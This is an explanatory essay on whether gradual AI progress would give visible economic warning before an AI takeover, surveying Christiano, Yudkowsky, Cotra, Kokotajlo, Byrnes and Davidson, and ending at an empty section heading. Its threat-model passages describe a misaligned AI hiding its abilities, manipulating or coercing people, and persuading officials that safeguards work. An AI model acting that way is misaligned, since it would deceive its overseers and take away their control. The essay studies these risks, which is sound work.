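# Whether Continuous AI Progress Means a Gradual and Visible End to AI's Dependence on Humans

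## The claim and the five premises behind it

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which AI systems gain lasting control over the world's major decisions against the will of humans, whether or not humans survive it. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how much warning the world would have. Some expect clear warning because AI runs on machines that people build, power and repair. They reason that if AI improves step by step, AI systems will have to take on most of that work, and much of the rest of the economy, before any of them could do without people, and that nobody could overlook a change of that size. Critics reply that AI's capability can rise smoothly while its physical independence or strategic position changes within months.

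In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander traces the dispute to a 2008 debate. The economist Robin Hanson expected an AI revolution as gradual as the Industrial Revolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expected one that would take between a few hours and a few years, depending on where one starts counting. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, defended the gradual view in a 2018 essay and debated Yudkowsky in 2021. Alexander explains that the answer matters because gradual change would let people test AI systems slightly weaker than humans, see how they behave and bring governments on board, while sudden change would require safety methods to be ready beforehand, with no chance of trial and error.

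Both sides worry about misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. Misalignment does not necessarily lead to a takeover. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that such systems would be more likely to cooperate with humans or avoid them than to subjugate them. The dispute about warning concerns the case where some system would take control if it could.

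### Takeoff, continuous and slow

Takeoff is the transition from AI that is useful to AI that is overwhelmingly powerful. CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, defines its speed as how quickly AI systems become dramatically more powerful and cause major changes in society. This definition covers both AI's power and its effect on society, which may grow at different rates. Writers also use different starting points. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* measures from human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy gave more weight to an earlier period, which starts when AI already has a huge impact but falls short of humans and ends when it reaches human level. Most of the argument about dependence concerns this earlier period, because AI would still need people then and people could still act on what they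 saw.

A takeoff is continuous when capability rises without large jumps, so that slightly weaker systems precede every powerful one. The rise can be fast or slow. Christiano gives a measurable definition of slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Christiano expects this because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and should be almost as useful. World output now doubles about every 25 years, and doubling in four would require growth of roughly 19 per cent a year.

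A numerical example shows how the two ideas differ. If AI systems do work equal to 1 per cent of all human labour, and the amount triples every year, the yearly figures run 1, 3, 9, 27, 81 and 243 per cent. The total grows by only about 2 per cent a week, yet it climbs from 9 to 81 per cent of human labour in two years. If the amount triples every month instead, growth is still under 4 per cent a day, and an observer who checked daily would never find a break in the curve, but the climb from 1 to 243 per cent takes five months. That takeoff is continuous but fails Christiano's test, because output doubles within a year without a four-year doubling first.

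Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, where the height barely changes from one millimetre to the next but the slope is very steep. Davidson's 2023 model forecast such progress, with about three years between AI able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within a year. A takeoff can also last decades and still contain breakthroughs that nobody could have predicted from earlier progress.

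Slowness and continuity also help in different ways, as *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* points out. Slowness gives society time to work out a response. Continuity lets developers use one generation of AI to make the next one safe, which can work even when generations follow each other quickly.

### Dependence on humans, and the point of no return

AI's dependence on humans is the extent to which AI systems would stop running or growing if people stopped working for them. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, measures it by imagining that every human is removed from a sector and asking how far output would fall. Cotra writes that output would fall by 100 per cent in every major sector, and that this has always been true. Combine harvesters, for example, would sit idle. The opposite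 extreme is what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, meaning AI systems and machinery that could keep running and multiplying if every human died.

In late 2026 AI needs people at almost every physical step. People build the data centres, build and run the power plants that supply them, and make and install replacement parts for the grid. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that an AI processor lasts about five to seven years, so the supply of new ones cannot stop for long. That supply begins in specialised quartz mines and passes through chip plants whose engineers keep much of the necessary know-how in their heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans*, a 2026 debate between Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Lee suggested that if the whole semiconductor workforce vanished and left its machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.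 He also listed jobs such as climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable. Factories already make humanoid robots by the thousand, but Cotra, who expects rapid progress, conceded that they were not yet very useful. AI also depends on people for money and legal permission. Investors and customers pay for the chips and electricity, and can stop paying. Governments decide what may operate and where, which is one reason Lee gave for the slow spread of driverless taxis.

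In the 2020 essay *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that the most important date for anyone trying to prevent a takeover is the point of no return, after which humans have lost most of their ability to prevent it. That date may be neither the day of the takeover nor the day AI stops depending on humans. Kokotajlo imagines a laboratory that has built a superhuman AI and kept it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, rival developers will soon have their own, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The takeover might still take years, but the outcome would already be settled. Kokotajlo adds that humans may lose their influence over several years rather than on a single day.

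### The argument in five steps

What follows is a reconstruction. No single author states the argument in this form, though parts of it appear in several places.

1. AI capability grows continuously.
2. People put weaker systems to work widely, so that the economic effect of those systems is nearly as large as that of the strongest.
3. AI's independence from human labour rises in step with that use.
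4. No takeover is possible, or worth attempting, until independence is nearly complete.
5. People will see this happening in time to respond.

The conclusion is that AI systems will visibly run most of the economy before any of them could take over, and that the world will therefore see the danger coming.

The first two premises come from Christiano's 2018 essay, which Yudkowsky goes through passage by passage in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). Christiano wrote that "merely very powerful" AI would come before incredibly powerful AI, and that a slightly weaker system would bring growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

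Much of the fourth premise comes from AI Impacts. An AI that killed everyone today would destroy itself, because it would lose its electricity and its supply of chips. Even a very capable system would be relying on skills it had never tried, unless it practised them first. The fifth premise applies to that practice, because people would notice an AI making semiconductors or maintaining its own grid much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* goes further and says that humans would attack a conventional robot infrastructure before the AI could finish it.

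Of the five premises, writers most often leave the third unstated. Something close to it appears in Planned Obsolescence, where Cotra predicts that AI companies and chip makers will race to automate their own work once AI can do it, with a delay of at most a couple of years. Cotra made this prediction to defend a forecast that self-sufficient AI will more likely than not exist within ten years, not to reassure readers that there will be warning.

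Each premise builds on the ones before it. The first, continuity, guarantees that intermediate systems will exist, and the second holds that they will be deployed in the economy. The third treats their share of economic activity as a usable measure of how far they could manage without humans. The fourth holds that a takeover can't happen until that share is nearly total. These four premises establish only the order of events, and the fifth adds that people can use that order as a warning.

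Without continuity, a system capable of takeover might arrive before anyone could learn from a slightly weaker one. But a person can accept continuity and still reject any of the later premises.

Yudkowsky rejects the second premise. He also doubts the first, but concedes that some step in the process is always continuous and denies that this settles anything about effects. A forerunner with 95 per cent of the technology may have almost none of the impact. Chimpanzees, he argues, have at least 95 per cent of the human brain's design and are nowhere near building a power station. Ordinary institutional delay could produce a similar gap even if the technology had no threshold at which its impact jumped. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines the "diffusion gap" as the time between AI that could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them.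 He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it lasts less than ten. In a long gap, experts would know about the intermediate systems while most offices carried on much as before.

Farming shows how someone could accept that AI will be widely used and still reject the third premise. Cotra estimates that without modern machinery, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent. On that estimate, the machines multiply output more than tenfold, yet they still depend completely on people. AI's share of the economy could likewise climb for years while AI remained just as dependent, until the last few human jobs disappeared at about the same time. AI could also become independent before it ran much of the economy. Cotra raises the possibility that very capable AI would direct laboratory work towards tiny, partly biological machines that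 copy themselves, and so skip the long build-up of robots.

On the fourth premise, Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over and keep firm control while still relying on humans for key physical tasks, perhaps by manipulating or coercing the people they needed. Kokotajlo's argument in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* requires less. He says a misaligned AI need only neutralise its opposition, for instance by persuading officials that the existing safeguards work, and after that delay works in its favour. Other writers argue that one group might gain a decisive strategic advantage while people still staffed its factories. Such an advantage is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to achieve complete world domination.

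The remaining position is to accept the first four premises but doubt the fifth. Cotra expects an "ambiguous period" in which robots and AI do most of the work of producing AI, people do occasional tasks, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are. Even an unmistakable change might not bring a useful response. Yudkowsky compares this to the Covid pandemic, which every government could see but which in 2021 had not set off a scramble to build more vaccine factories. Kokotajlo describes a world in which weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down.

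The optimist accepts all five premises and expects AI-run factories, mines and power plants to spread visibly over a period of years, while smaller failures show people what needs fixing. Governments would then have ample evidence before any AI could manage without humans. Someone can be optimistic that this warning will come and still fear that the world will fail to use the time it gives them.

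The pessimist may accept that capability rises smoothly, but expects humans to lose control while they still run the grid and economic growth looks ordinary. Kokotajlo sees a good chance that the point of no return will come years before growth speeds up. In Yudkowsky's version, growth stays at about 5 per cent a year, and then everyone dies within seconds.

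## Why weaker AI should transform the economy first

### The case for a gradual rise

Christiano argued for the second premise in 2018 by saying that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build and almost as useful. The same argument applies to most technologies. Somebody usually builds the worse version first, and people use it without waiting for the better one. For AI, this means that before anyone can build a system that doubles world output in a year, other people will have built and sold systems that raise annual growth to perhaps 50 per cent. Christiano expected years, rather than months or decades, to separate those two stages. He thinks the history of technology supports his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

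He answers most objections by arguing that a weaker version would come first. If a powerful AI could improve itself, a cruder AI could already do so more slowly. Similarly, before anyone could produce a leap by enlarging a trained model, someone will have trained a smaller one and sold what it could do.

Christiano's test requires world output to grow by an average of about 19 per cent a year for four years before it grows by 100 per cent in any single year. He also expects output to double over eight years (about 9 per cent a year) before it doubles over two (about 41 per cent a year). The world economy currently grows by about 3 per cent a year.

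A very quick takeoff can still count as slow if output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Suppose growth starts at 3 per cent and triples every year, to 9, 27, 81 and then 243 per cent. Output rises about 2.6-fold over the first four years, so the takeoff counts as slow, although people would see only three years of abnormal growth before output more than tripled in one. If growth instead runs at 3 per cent for three years, then 30, then 300, output rises by only 42 per cent in the four years before it quadruples in one, so the takeoff counts as fast. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* points out that this could happen even with smooth progress in AI, because AI starts as a small part of the economy.

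Christiano meant a fast takeoff to be quicker than anything in the historical record. Kokotajlo checked this for AI Impacts by searching estimates of past world output for doublings that were not preceded by one taking four times as long. He found two, both from around the agricultural revolution. Christiano accepted the correction but doubted the ancient figures. Jumps of this relative size therefore seem rare but not unknown.

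The argument also depends on nobody skipping the weaker versions, which Christiano expects competition to prevent. One well-funded newcomer can jump ahead of everybody in a small field, but where many firms spend heavily, someone has usually tried the easy improvements already, and each further gain is expensive. In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano guessed that the world was spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected trillions before the decisive period. At that scale, a laboratory could hardly surprise the world by outspending its rivals.

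Christiano made one testable forecast, that revenue from Codex, OpenAI's then-new coding model, would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would give at most $320 million in 2026. Revenue from coding assistants has grown far faster, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Christiano underestimated the speed, but he was roughly right that progress would be continuous, since it came through a long run of releases, each more useful than the last. The outcome does little to refute Yudkowsky, who had said he would not be very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two.

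In his 2022 post *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano added an argument about training. Yudkowsky often imagines an AI that hides its abilities until it is strong enough to win, and he thinks complete concealment would change its incentives in a way that partial concealment would not. Christiano replies that developers constantly train their systems to do impressive things. Training adjusts a model towards whatever scores well, so it works against any model that holds back. He concludes that by the time some AI can design molecular machines, earlier ones will have shown their developers something slightly less impressive.

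This argument is persuasive for abilities that developers test. But training cannot penalise a model for hiding a skill that nobody thought to look for, and a skill that developers know about does not affect the economy until they release the model, which they may not want to do. Yudkowsky describes operators who keep quiet about an AI that can half-design such machines, because a demonstration would attract unwelcome attention and the designs would not yet be good enough to be worth that attention.

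Christiano's 2022 post also addresses the scenario in which an AI overpowers humanity with exotic technology of this kind. He writes that before any system can do that, other systems will have either radically advanced human research or killed people "in more boring ways".

### Most of the design, little of the effect

Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that a precursor with 95 per cent of the design may not have even 10 per cent of the effect, because a system built on nineteen of the twenty necessary insights may be useless until somebody finds the twentieth. His examples include chimpanzees, the Wright brothers' Flyer, the Go program AlphaGo and Bitcoin.

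Yudkowsky and Christiano mean different things by "a slightly worse version". A machine can be worse because it lacks an essential part, or it can work but be slow, small or expensive. Yudkowsky's examples are mostly about missing parts. Christiano told him that he had no strong view about precursors containing 90 per cent of the technology. His claim was about what earlier systems could do. He argued that if an AI could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, then years earlier another AI could have done so in a month, and that earlier AI would have been the one to take off.

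None of the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer flew under power, so Yudkowsky is right that ability jumped. But the jump had little immediate effect on the world. The Flyer's longest flight in 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and more than a decade passed before aircraft mattered much in war or trade. This fits Christiano's remark about Codex that people tend to build the first version of a technology somewhat before it would be a very big deal and then improve it.

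Similarly, nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. Yet Bitcoin began in 2009 with almost no users and took about twelve years to reach a total value of a trillion dollars. Amazon, another of Yudkowsky's examples, overtook its rivals but remained tiny compared with the world economy for years. These cases support his point about precursors, but none of them shows a new invention transforming the economy as soon as it worked.

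AlphaGo is stronger evidence for Yudkowsky's view. DeepMind built it mostly from known techniques, yet it broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano answers that jumps like this happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had led, and that this one amounted to a few years of ordinary progress. He expected Go strength to follow a fairly predictable curve once researchers allowed for spending, though he said he did not know the details. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, grants that researchers can draw a gradual curve afterwards, but replies that AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol was still a shock. That is a fair point about forecasting, but hardly anyone's income depends on Go, so AlphaGo cannot show how quickly an economy responds to a jump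 in ability.

Humans are far more capable than chimpanzees and have had a far greater effect on the world. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled from rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees and again from chimpanzees to humans, but only the second step led to spaceships. Our ancestors' brains also grew gradually, so a gradual change in the brain produced an abrupt change in what they could do. The transition took about 7 million of the 500 million years since the Cambrian period. An equal fraction of AI's history since 1955 would be about one year, although Alexander calls that comparison forced.

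Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or building up culture. Small changes could therefore bring large gains in those abilities, because no earlier pressure had used the gains up. Alexander compares this to a company that improves its products for years without a sales department and then opens one. AI companies want their systems to be useful from the start, so they would take such gains as they appeared. Yudkowsky accepts that this should make AI's path look somewhat different, but he still thinks the human case proves that some small design changes bring very broad gains, whatever process finds them.

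Alexander came to think that the example should carry little weight, and that seems right on the question of order. The human case shows that a steep stretch exists somewhere, but not whether developers will reach it before or after they have sold a long series of weaker systems. They have already been selling such systems for years.

Yudkowsky's objection about timing is harder to answer. Christiano wrote that AI which is mediocre at self-improvement will precede AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees, but adds that the interval could be a month or an hour. Christiano needs a separate argument to show that it would last years.

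Christiano expects AI to overtake people in AI research while the field is still moving at a recognisably human pace, because at that point AI will contribute only about as much as they do. Progress would then speed up, which he illustrates with doubling times of twelve months, then six, then three. But intervals that keep halving add up to less than two years, however many there are. Limits on chips or experiments would presumably intervene at some stage. Even so, the gradual picture can leave very little time between AI that doubles the pace of research and AI that has left human researchers far behind.

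Yudkowsky also doubts that investment will go to the approach that matters most. A trillion-dollar AI industry might exist while the decisive system develops from an odd prototype at its edge, on which somebody spends a billion dollars before anyone else has spent a hundred million. How crowded a field is depends on how broadly it is defined. Flight in 1903 was fairly crowded if balloons and airships count, but much less so without them. Christiano responds that in large fields people usually notice a promising new approach and invest in it well before it overtakes the old one, citing solar power and digital computers. He concedes that his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if research spending jumped from a historical total of $100 billion to a trillion dollars in a single year.

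### People filling the gaps

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, gave another reason to expect gradual effects in his 2021 conversation with Yudkowsky. He argued that AI's impact should have few thresholds because people will do whatever AI cannot yet do. Suppose a line of work consists of a hundred tasks. AI takes over five of them at first, later fifteen, and later still fifty, while people do the rest. The work speeds up at every stage, and machines never replace the whole workforce at once.

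Ngo thinks culture made such a sharp difference to early humans because they had no other intelligent species to learn it from. If there had been one, he argues, they would have developed more gradually.

A simple calculation shows how much smoothing to expect. Suppose the economy consists of a hundred tasks that each take people the same time, AI does its share almost instantly, and the workers it frees move to the remaining tasks. When AI does fifteen tasks, output is up by about 18 per cent. At fifty it has doubled, at ninety it is ten times the original level, and at ninety-nine it is a hundred times. Early automation therefore has gentle effects, while the last few tasks matter far more. Ngo's argument does not show how quickly AI will master those last tasks.

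Yudkowsky accepted the mechanism but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. While people fill the gaps, he expects new industries that combine mostly human labour with one thing AI does well. He thinks their owners will take the profits and attempt nothing more ambitious, while regulation and slow adoption limit AI's use elsewhere. In terms of the calculation, AI would stay at five or fifteen tasks across most of the economy until some system no longer needs the human economy. Gap-filling rules out a sudden handover only if firms keep giving AI more of the work as it becomes able to do it.

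Ngo also asked how far AI could get in science before it had general intelligence in Yudkowsky's sense. He expected it to become better at research than people of low ability, and thought it would be strange if progress then stalled in the narrow range between them and Einstein. Yudkowsky suspected that systems trained by the methods of the time, without much general intelligence, would stall below that range. Since then, AI was a useful but unreliable assistant for several years and has gone on to produce new mathematics. If these systems now have the general intelligence Yudkowsky had in mind, as he could argue, they acquired it in stages.

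He had already conceded that the range of human ability was somewhat wider than he had thought, because the Alpha series of Go programs took a couple of years to go from professional strength to beating the world's best players.

### A new learning algorithm

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that learns the way brains do, disputes the first premise as well as the second. In *Foom and doom 1* (2025), he predicts that superintelligence, meaning AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field, will come from a learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, get most of their power from imitating human text, and Byrnes does not believe that more training or better tools will make them superintelligent. His evidence that something better is possible is the human cortex, which he regards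 as more or less a single learning algorithm that nobody understands. People invented both farming and rockets with the same brain design.

The jump comes from how such an algorithm would compete with language models. In its early stages it would do nothing that they could not do better, so it would earn little and attract few researchers. It would start to look impressive only when it was nearly finished. Byrnes guesses that superintelligence would then take zero to thirty more person-years of research and arrive within two years, whereas AI 2027 puts the research needed at millions of person-years. At the low end of Byrnes's guess, a single training run would produce impressive results and reach superintelligence in the same week. He compares this to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, which took a lot of work to bring to the level of a skilled human and very little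 more to take far beyond it.

Byrnes also guesses that training would use about a thousandth of the computing power that developers used for language models in 2022, perhaps no more than one gaming graphics card supplies. The new AI would probably not reach the market before it was superintelligent, and no four-year doubling would precede it. If he is right, Christiano's weaker versions would exist only as research prototypes that nobody had a reason to buy.

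Gradualists answer that this algorithm would have crude versions too. They say someone would run an inefficient one on an enormous cluster of chips more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, and would use it to automate much of AI research. Developers could also combine it with language models, which would spread the gains over a longer period. Gradualists also argue that evolution built the brain from innovations that were each useful when they appeared, so a partial copy of the brain's algorithm should be useful too. This last argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who copies a finished steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the final piece goes in.

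Go gives evidence for both sides. Across the field, programs took many years to climb through the range of human players. But one version of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo's self-taught successor, went from about the level of the world's thousandth-best player to beyond the best in roughly 25 hours of a single training run.

Byrnes challenges gradualists to name a bottleneck that would let the new algorithm do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work. Their best candidate is efficiency. The first versions might need a thousand times as much computing power as a human brain to learn the same things, and researchers would take a while to close that gap. The algorithm does not exist yet, so nobody can study it to settle the matter, and Byrnes presents his own figures as guesses.

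Byrnes concedes that such breakthroughs are rare where large profits are at stake. To show that people can fail to find an idea they badly want, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. AI has since produced new mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that language models face a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. But a better algorithm may still exist, and AI that can do original research might find it sooner than people would. Byrnes expected people to find it, but said he was not sure he even cared if language models did so instead.

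### What Christiano concedes

Christiano has never presented gradual change as certain. Alexander reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three, and Christiano himself has put the figure at around 30 per cent. He has also put the chance of the stranger sort of world that Yudkowsky expects at 10 to 20 per cent. He thinks a sudden takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day change their minds.

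In his 2022 post, he sees a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt "coup" that left people little opportunity to resist. Once AI has a large impact, he expects the world to be unrecognisably transformed within years rather than decades, with a real chance that it takes months. He expects less than a year between a world where AI is "only involved in R&D" and one where it controls everything and armed robots are everywhere.

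That last estimate comes from a passage about whether people will hasten a takeover by giving AI control of weapons. Christiano thinks they might, but that this would bring the takeover forward by less than a year. He does not say that robots must spread through the economy before AI can seize power. In the five-step argument, he supports the claim that weaker systems will have large effects first, but gives no support to the claim that AI must be nearly independent of human labour before it can take over.

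Christiano's forecast offers only limited reassurance. He gives about a 30% chance that the economic warning never appears. Even if it does appear, a takeoff that passes his test could still go from ordinary growth to a tripling of output within a few years. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether the economy will visibly speed up before an AI takeover, but both think the takeover itself could be sudden. If Christiano's estimate is right, keeping AI out of everything except research would delay a takeover by less than a year.

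## Whether economic output would show the change

Christiano expects powerful AI to show up first as faster economic growth. That growth could serve as a warning only if firms put new abilities to work soon after they appear. A model that can do an accountant's job adds nothing to output until a firm uses it for accounting, and by then developers may have a much stronger model.

### Separate skills, separate delays

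Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, treats faster growth as an effect of AI capability, because he thinks other possible causes, such as fusion power and space mining, are unlikely to matter within twenty years. On this view, growth will speed up, to perhaps 9 per cent a year or more, some time after AI acquires certain skills. The point of no return, after which humans can do little to prevent a takeover, also follows AI's acquisition of certain skills, but these may be different skills and the delay may be much shorter.

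Suppose AI capability rises smoothly, and in year 4 AI acquires the skills to transform the economy. It then takes eight years to spread, so growth speeds up in year 12. The skills that lead to a point of no return arrive later, in year 9, but need only one year to have their effect. Humans then lose control in year 10, two years before growth speeds up.

Kokotajlo concludes that anyone who expects the two dates to coincide must show that the skills are closely related and the delays are similar. An optimist needs to show only that growth will speed up first by a useful margin, but this still depends on both delays. Kokotajlo does not say the order is certain, and allows that the point of no return could come years after growth speeds up.

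Kokotajlo expects a long economic delay for mostly mundane reasons. New abilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. To speed up the whole economy, AI has to replace people in many jobs, so it must cost less than they do. A system that secretly steered a political faction, by contrast, might be worth a million dollars a day. Firms also have to design products, test them and build factories, while competing with established companies whose factories are already paid for. In a cold war, governments might keep their best AI off the market. As a historical precedent, he cites European conquest, most of which came before world economic growth accelerated.

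Two of his scenarios show how the doubling test, which is whether output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, could mislead. In the first, weaker AI systems earn fortunes and smaller failures alarm everyone, but the technology takes years to spread, and world growth then jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent. This counts as a fast takeoff, although people had plenty of warning. In the second, a government requisitions the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI is clever enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return passes. Because the AI is so expensive and works under restrictions, output afterwards doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the world passes Christiano's test only after it is too late.

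### How quickly AI products reach the market

In a later comment on his essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was not persuaded and still expected growth to accelerate first, partly because AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier products. Firms could then deploy a new system and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better version existed. Kokotajlo found the examples helpful but said they did not significantly change his position.

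Christiano's reply is plausible for software, which a developer can send to millions of customers in a day. But AI may also shorten the wait for the next version. Kokotajlo's essay describes a scenario in which AI speeds up research so much that, by the time one generation of tools has raised world growth above 3 per cent, developers have already built several better ones, at least one of which can bring about a point of no return very quickly.

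Christiano has since moved some way towards this view. In a comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent, with almost all of that probability on cases close to the boundary. One reason a takeoff might be fast is that AI systems may work mostly on AI research. If half of AI's labour went into that research, progress would speed up significantly when AI was doing the work of millions of people, rather than billions. A few million workers are about a thousandth of the world's workforce, so a change that transformed AI research might hardly affect world output.

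### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes capability takeoff from impact takeoff. Capability takeoff is the improvement of AI systems as they collectively approach and surpass human intelligence. Impact takeoff is the transition from AI that matters to the world, for instance by adding about $5 trillion a year to output, to AI that transforms it, for instance by raising the growth rate roughly tenfold. Davidson thinks impact takeoff probably matters more but is harder to forecast because it also depends on regulation and scarce equipment.

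Davidson forecasts that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of tasks to being able to do all of them. This is a forecast of capability. He counts a task as one AI can do once organisations could profitably hand it to AI within a year if they made that a priority, which they may not do.

AI's economic impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. If AI becomes very capable within months but regulation and safety concerns keep it out of most work and ease only slowly, the impact could take decades. If firms adopt advanced AI more quickly than they adopted crude AI, the impact will be more sudden than the progress in capabilities. In Davidson's extreme case, regulation prevents almost any economic effect, so output would look ordinary until a misaligned system takes over by force.

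Physical shortages also hold output back. Davidson estimates that if the supply of thinking became unlimited while equipment and technology stayed the same, world output would rise only about fourfold. A simple version of the standard economic formula gives the same answer. Let C be the supply of thinking and K the supply of everything else, with both equal to 1 today and each given half the weight:

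Y = (½K^−0.5 + ½C^−0.5)^−2

Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson's model uses an exponent of −0.5, which expresses how poorly one input substitutes for the other. With ten times as much thinking, output rises 2.3-fold. With a hundred times as much, it rises 3.3-fold, and it can never exceed four times its original level. Shortages of the other input would therefore make output a poor guide to how capable AI had become, but a tripling of the world economy would still be obvious. The change would stay completely hidden only if something kept AI from being used.

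Davidson still uses GDP as a measure, because it tends to correlate with military power and technological progress and because few things other than AI could raise it sharply. But he warns that economic signs may appear long after AI acquires dangerous capabilities.

### Steam engines and skilled immigrants

Earlier technologies usually worked long before they raised output much. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, to pump water out of mines. It burned so much fuel that it paid mainly where coal was cheap, and its back-and-forth motion suited pumps but not mills. More than fifty years passed before factories used steam engines widely, and about a hundred before steamships and locomotives appeared. Steam engines were too heavy for most fields, so many farmers still ploughed with horses two centuries after Newcomen. For a while, railways increased the demand for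 horses, which carried goods between the station and the farm.

Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners gained little by swapping one large steam engine for one large motor. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. Computers had a similar delay, and in 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that they were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. A new general-purpose technology may even reduce output and employment at first, while firms pay to reorganise, according to a textbook summary by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt that Matthew Barnett cites in a comment on Kokotajlo's essay.

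In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They argue that organisations and laws change slowly, no matter how quickly models improve.

Critics reply that people had to do all the work of fitting steam engines into the economy, whereas a capable enough AI could do much of the work of fitting itself in. They compare such an AI to a skilled, educated immigrant who looks for openings without waiting for anyone to redesign a factory. A company can replace a freelance illustrator in an afternoon, even though it may need years to learn how to use a new tool.

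Byrnes gives an economic version of this argument in the discussion under *four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future ai*. When a population grows through births or immigration, demand and production both rise, and most products become cheaper. Byrnes expects the same of advanced AIs and thinks many economists go wrong by treating them as equipment. One commenter objected that AIs, unlike people, might not consume things for their own sake. Byrnes answered that AIs could create demand by pursuing ambitious projects, as Jeff Bezos does when he spends his money on rockets.

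The immigrant comparison can mislead too. Most immigrants do not reach senior positions within months, and an AI would face licensing rules, liability law and distrustful customers, however clever it was. The comparison also applies only to AI that can find its own way into a job. AI may spread like a tool until it can do that, and like a workforce afterwards. This is Davidson's case, in which delays shrink as AI improves. On that view, economic output would show little effect from AI for years and then a large effect within a short time, so the first few years would look much as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

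### What firms and workers report

The US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7 per cent said yes in September 2023 and about 10 per cent by late 2025. The question then covered only the production of goods and services. In November 2025 the Bureau broadened it to any business function, so the later figures form a separate series. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* (Kent Applied) reports that this series rose from 17.3 per cent in early November 2025 to 24.6 per cent in the two weeks ending 4 October 2026. The share is higher among firms with at least 250 employees. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) gives an average of 40.7 per cent for these firms over the six latest surveys as of October 2026.

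A firm that has drafted one letter with a chatbot counts the same in the Census figure as one that has automated half its work. Light use appears to be common, at least among managers.

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Sixty-nine per cent of their firms used AI, far more than in the Census survey, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what they achieved in that time, their output over a forty-hour week would rise by less than 4 per cent. Nine in ten reported no effect on productivity or employment at their own firms over the previous three years. The executives predicted an average productivity gain of 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or about half a per cent a year.

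The effect on total employment is also hard to find. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their workforce over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7 per cent said it had made no difference, a slightly higher share than two years earlier, when far fewer firms used AI. Among the rest, as many had added staff as had cut them.

In every sector except information, at least 92 per cent of firms reported no change. Overall figures like these could still hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for their first job. World output is still growing at its usual rate of about 3 per cent a year.

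### What AI can do has changed faster

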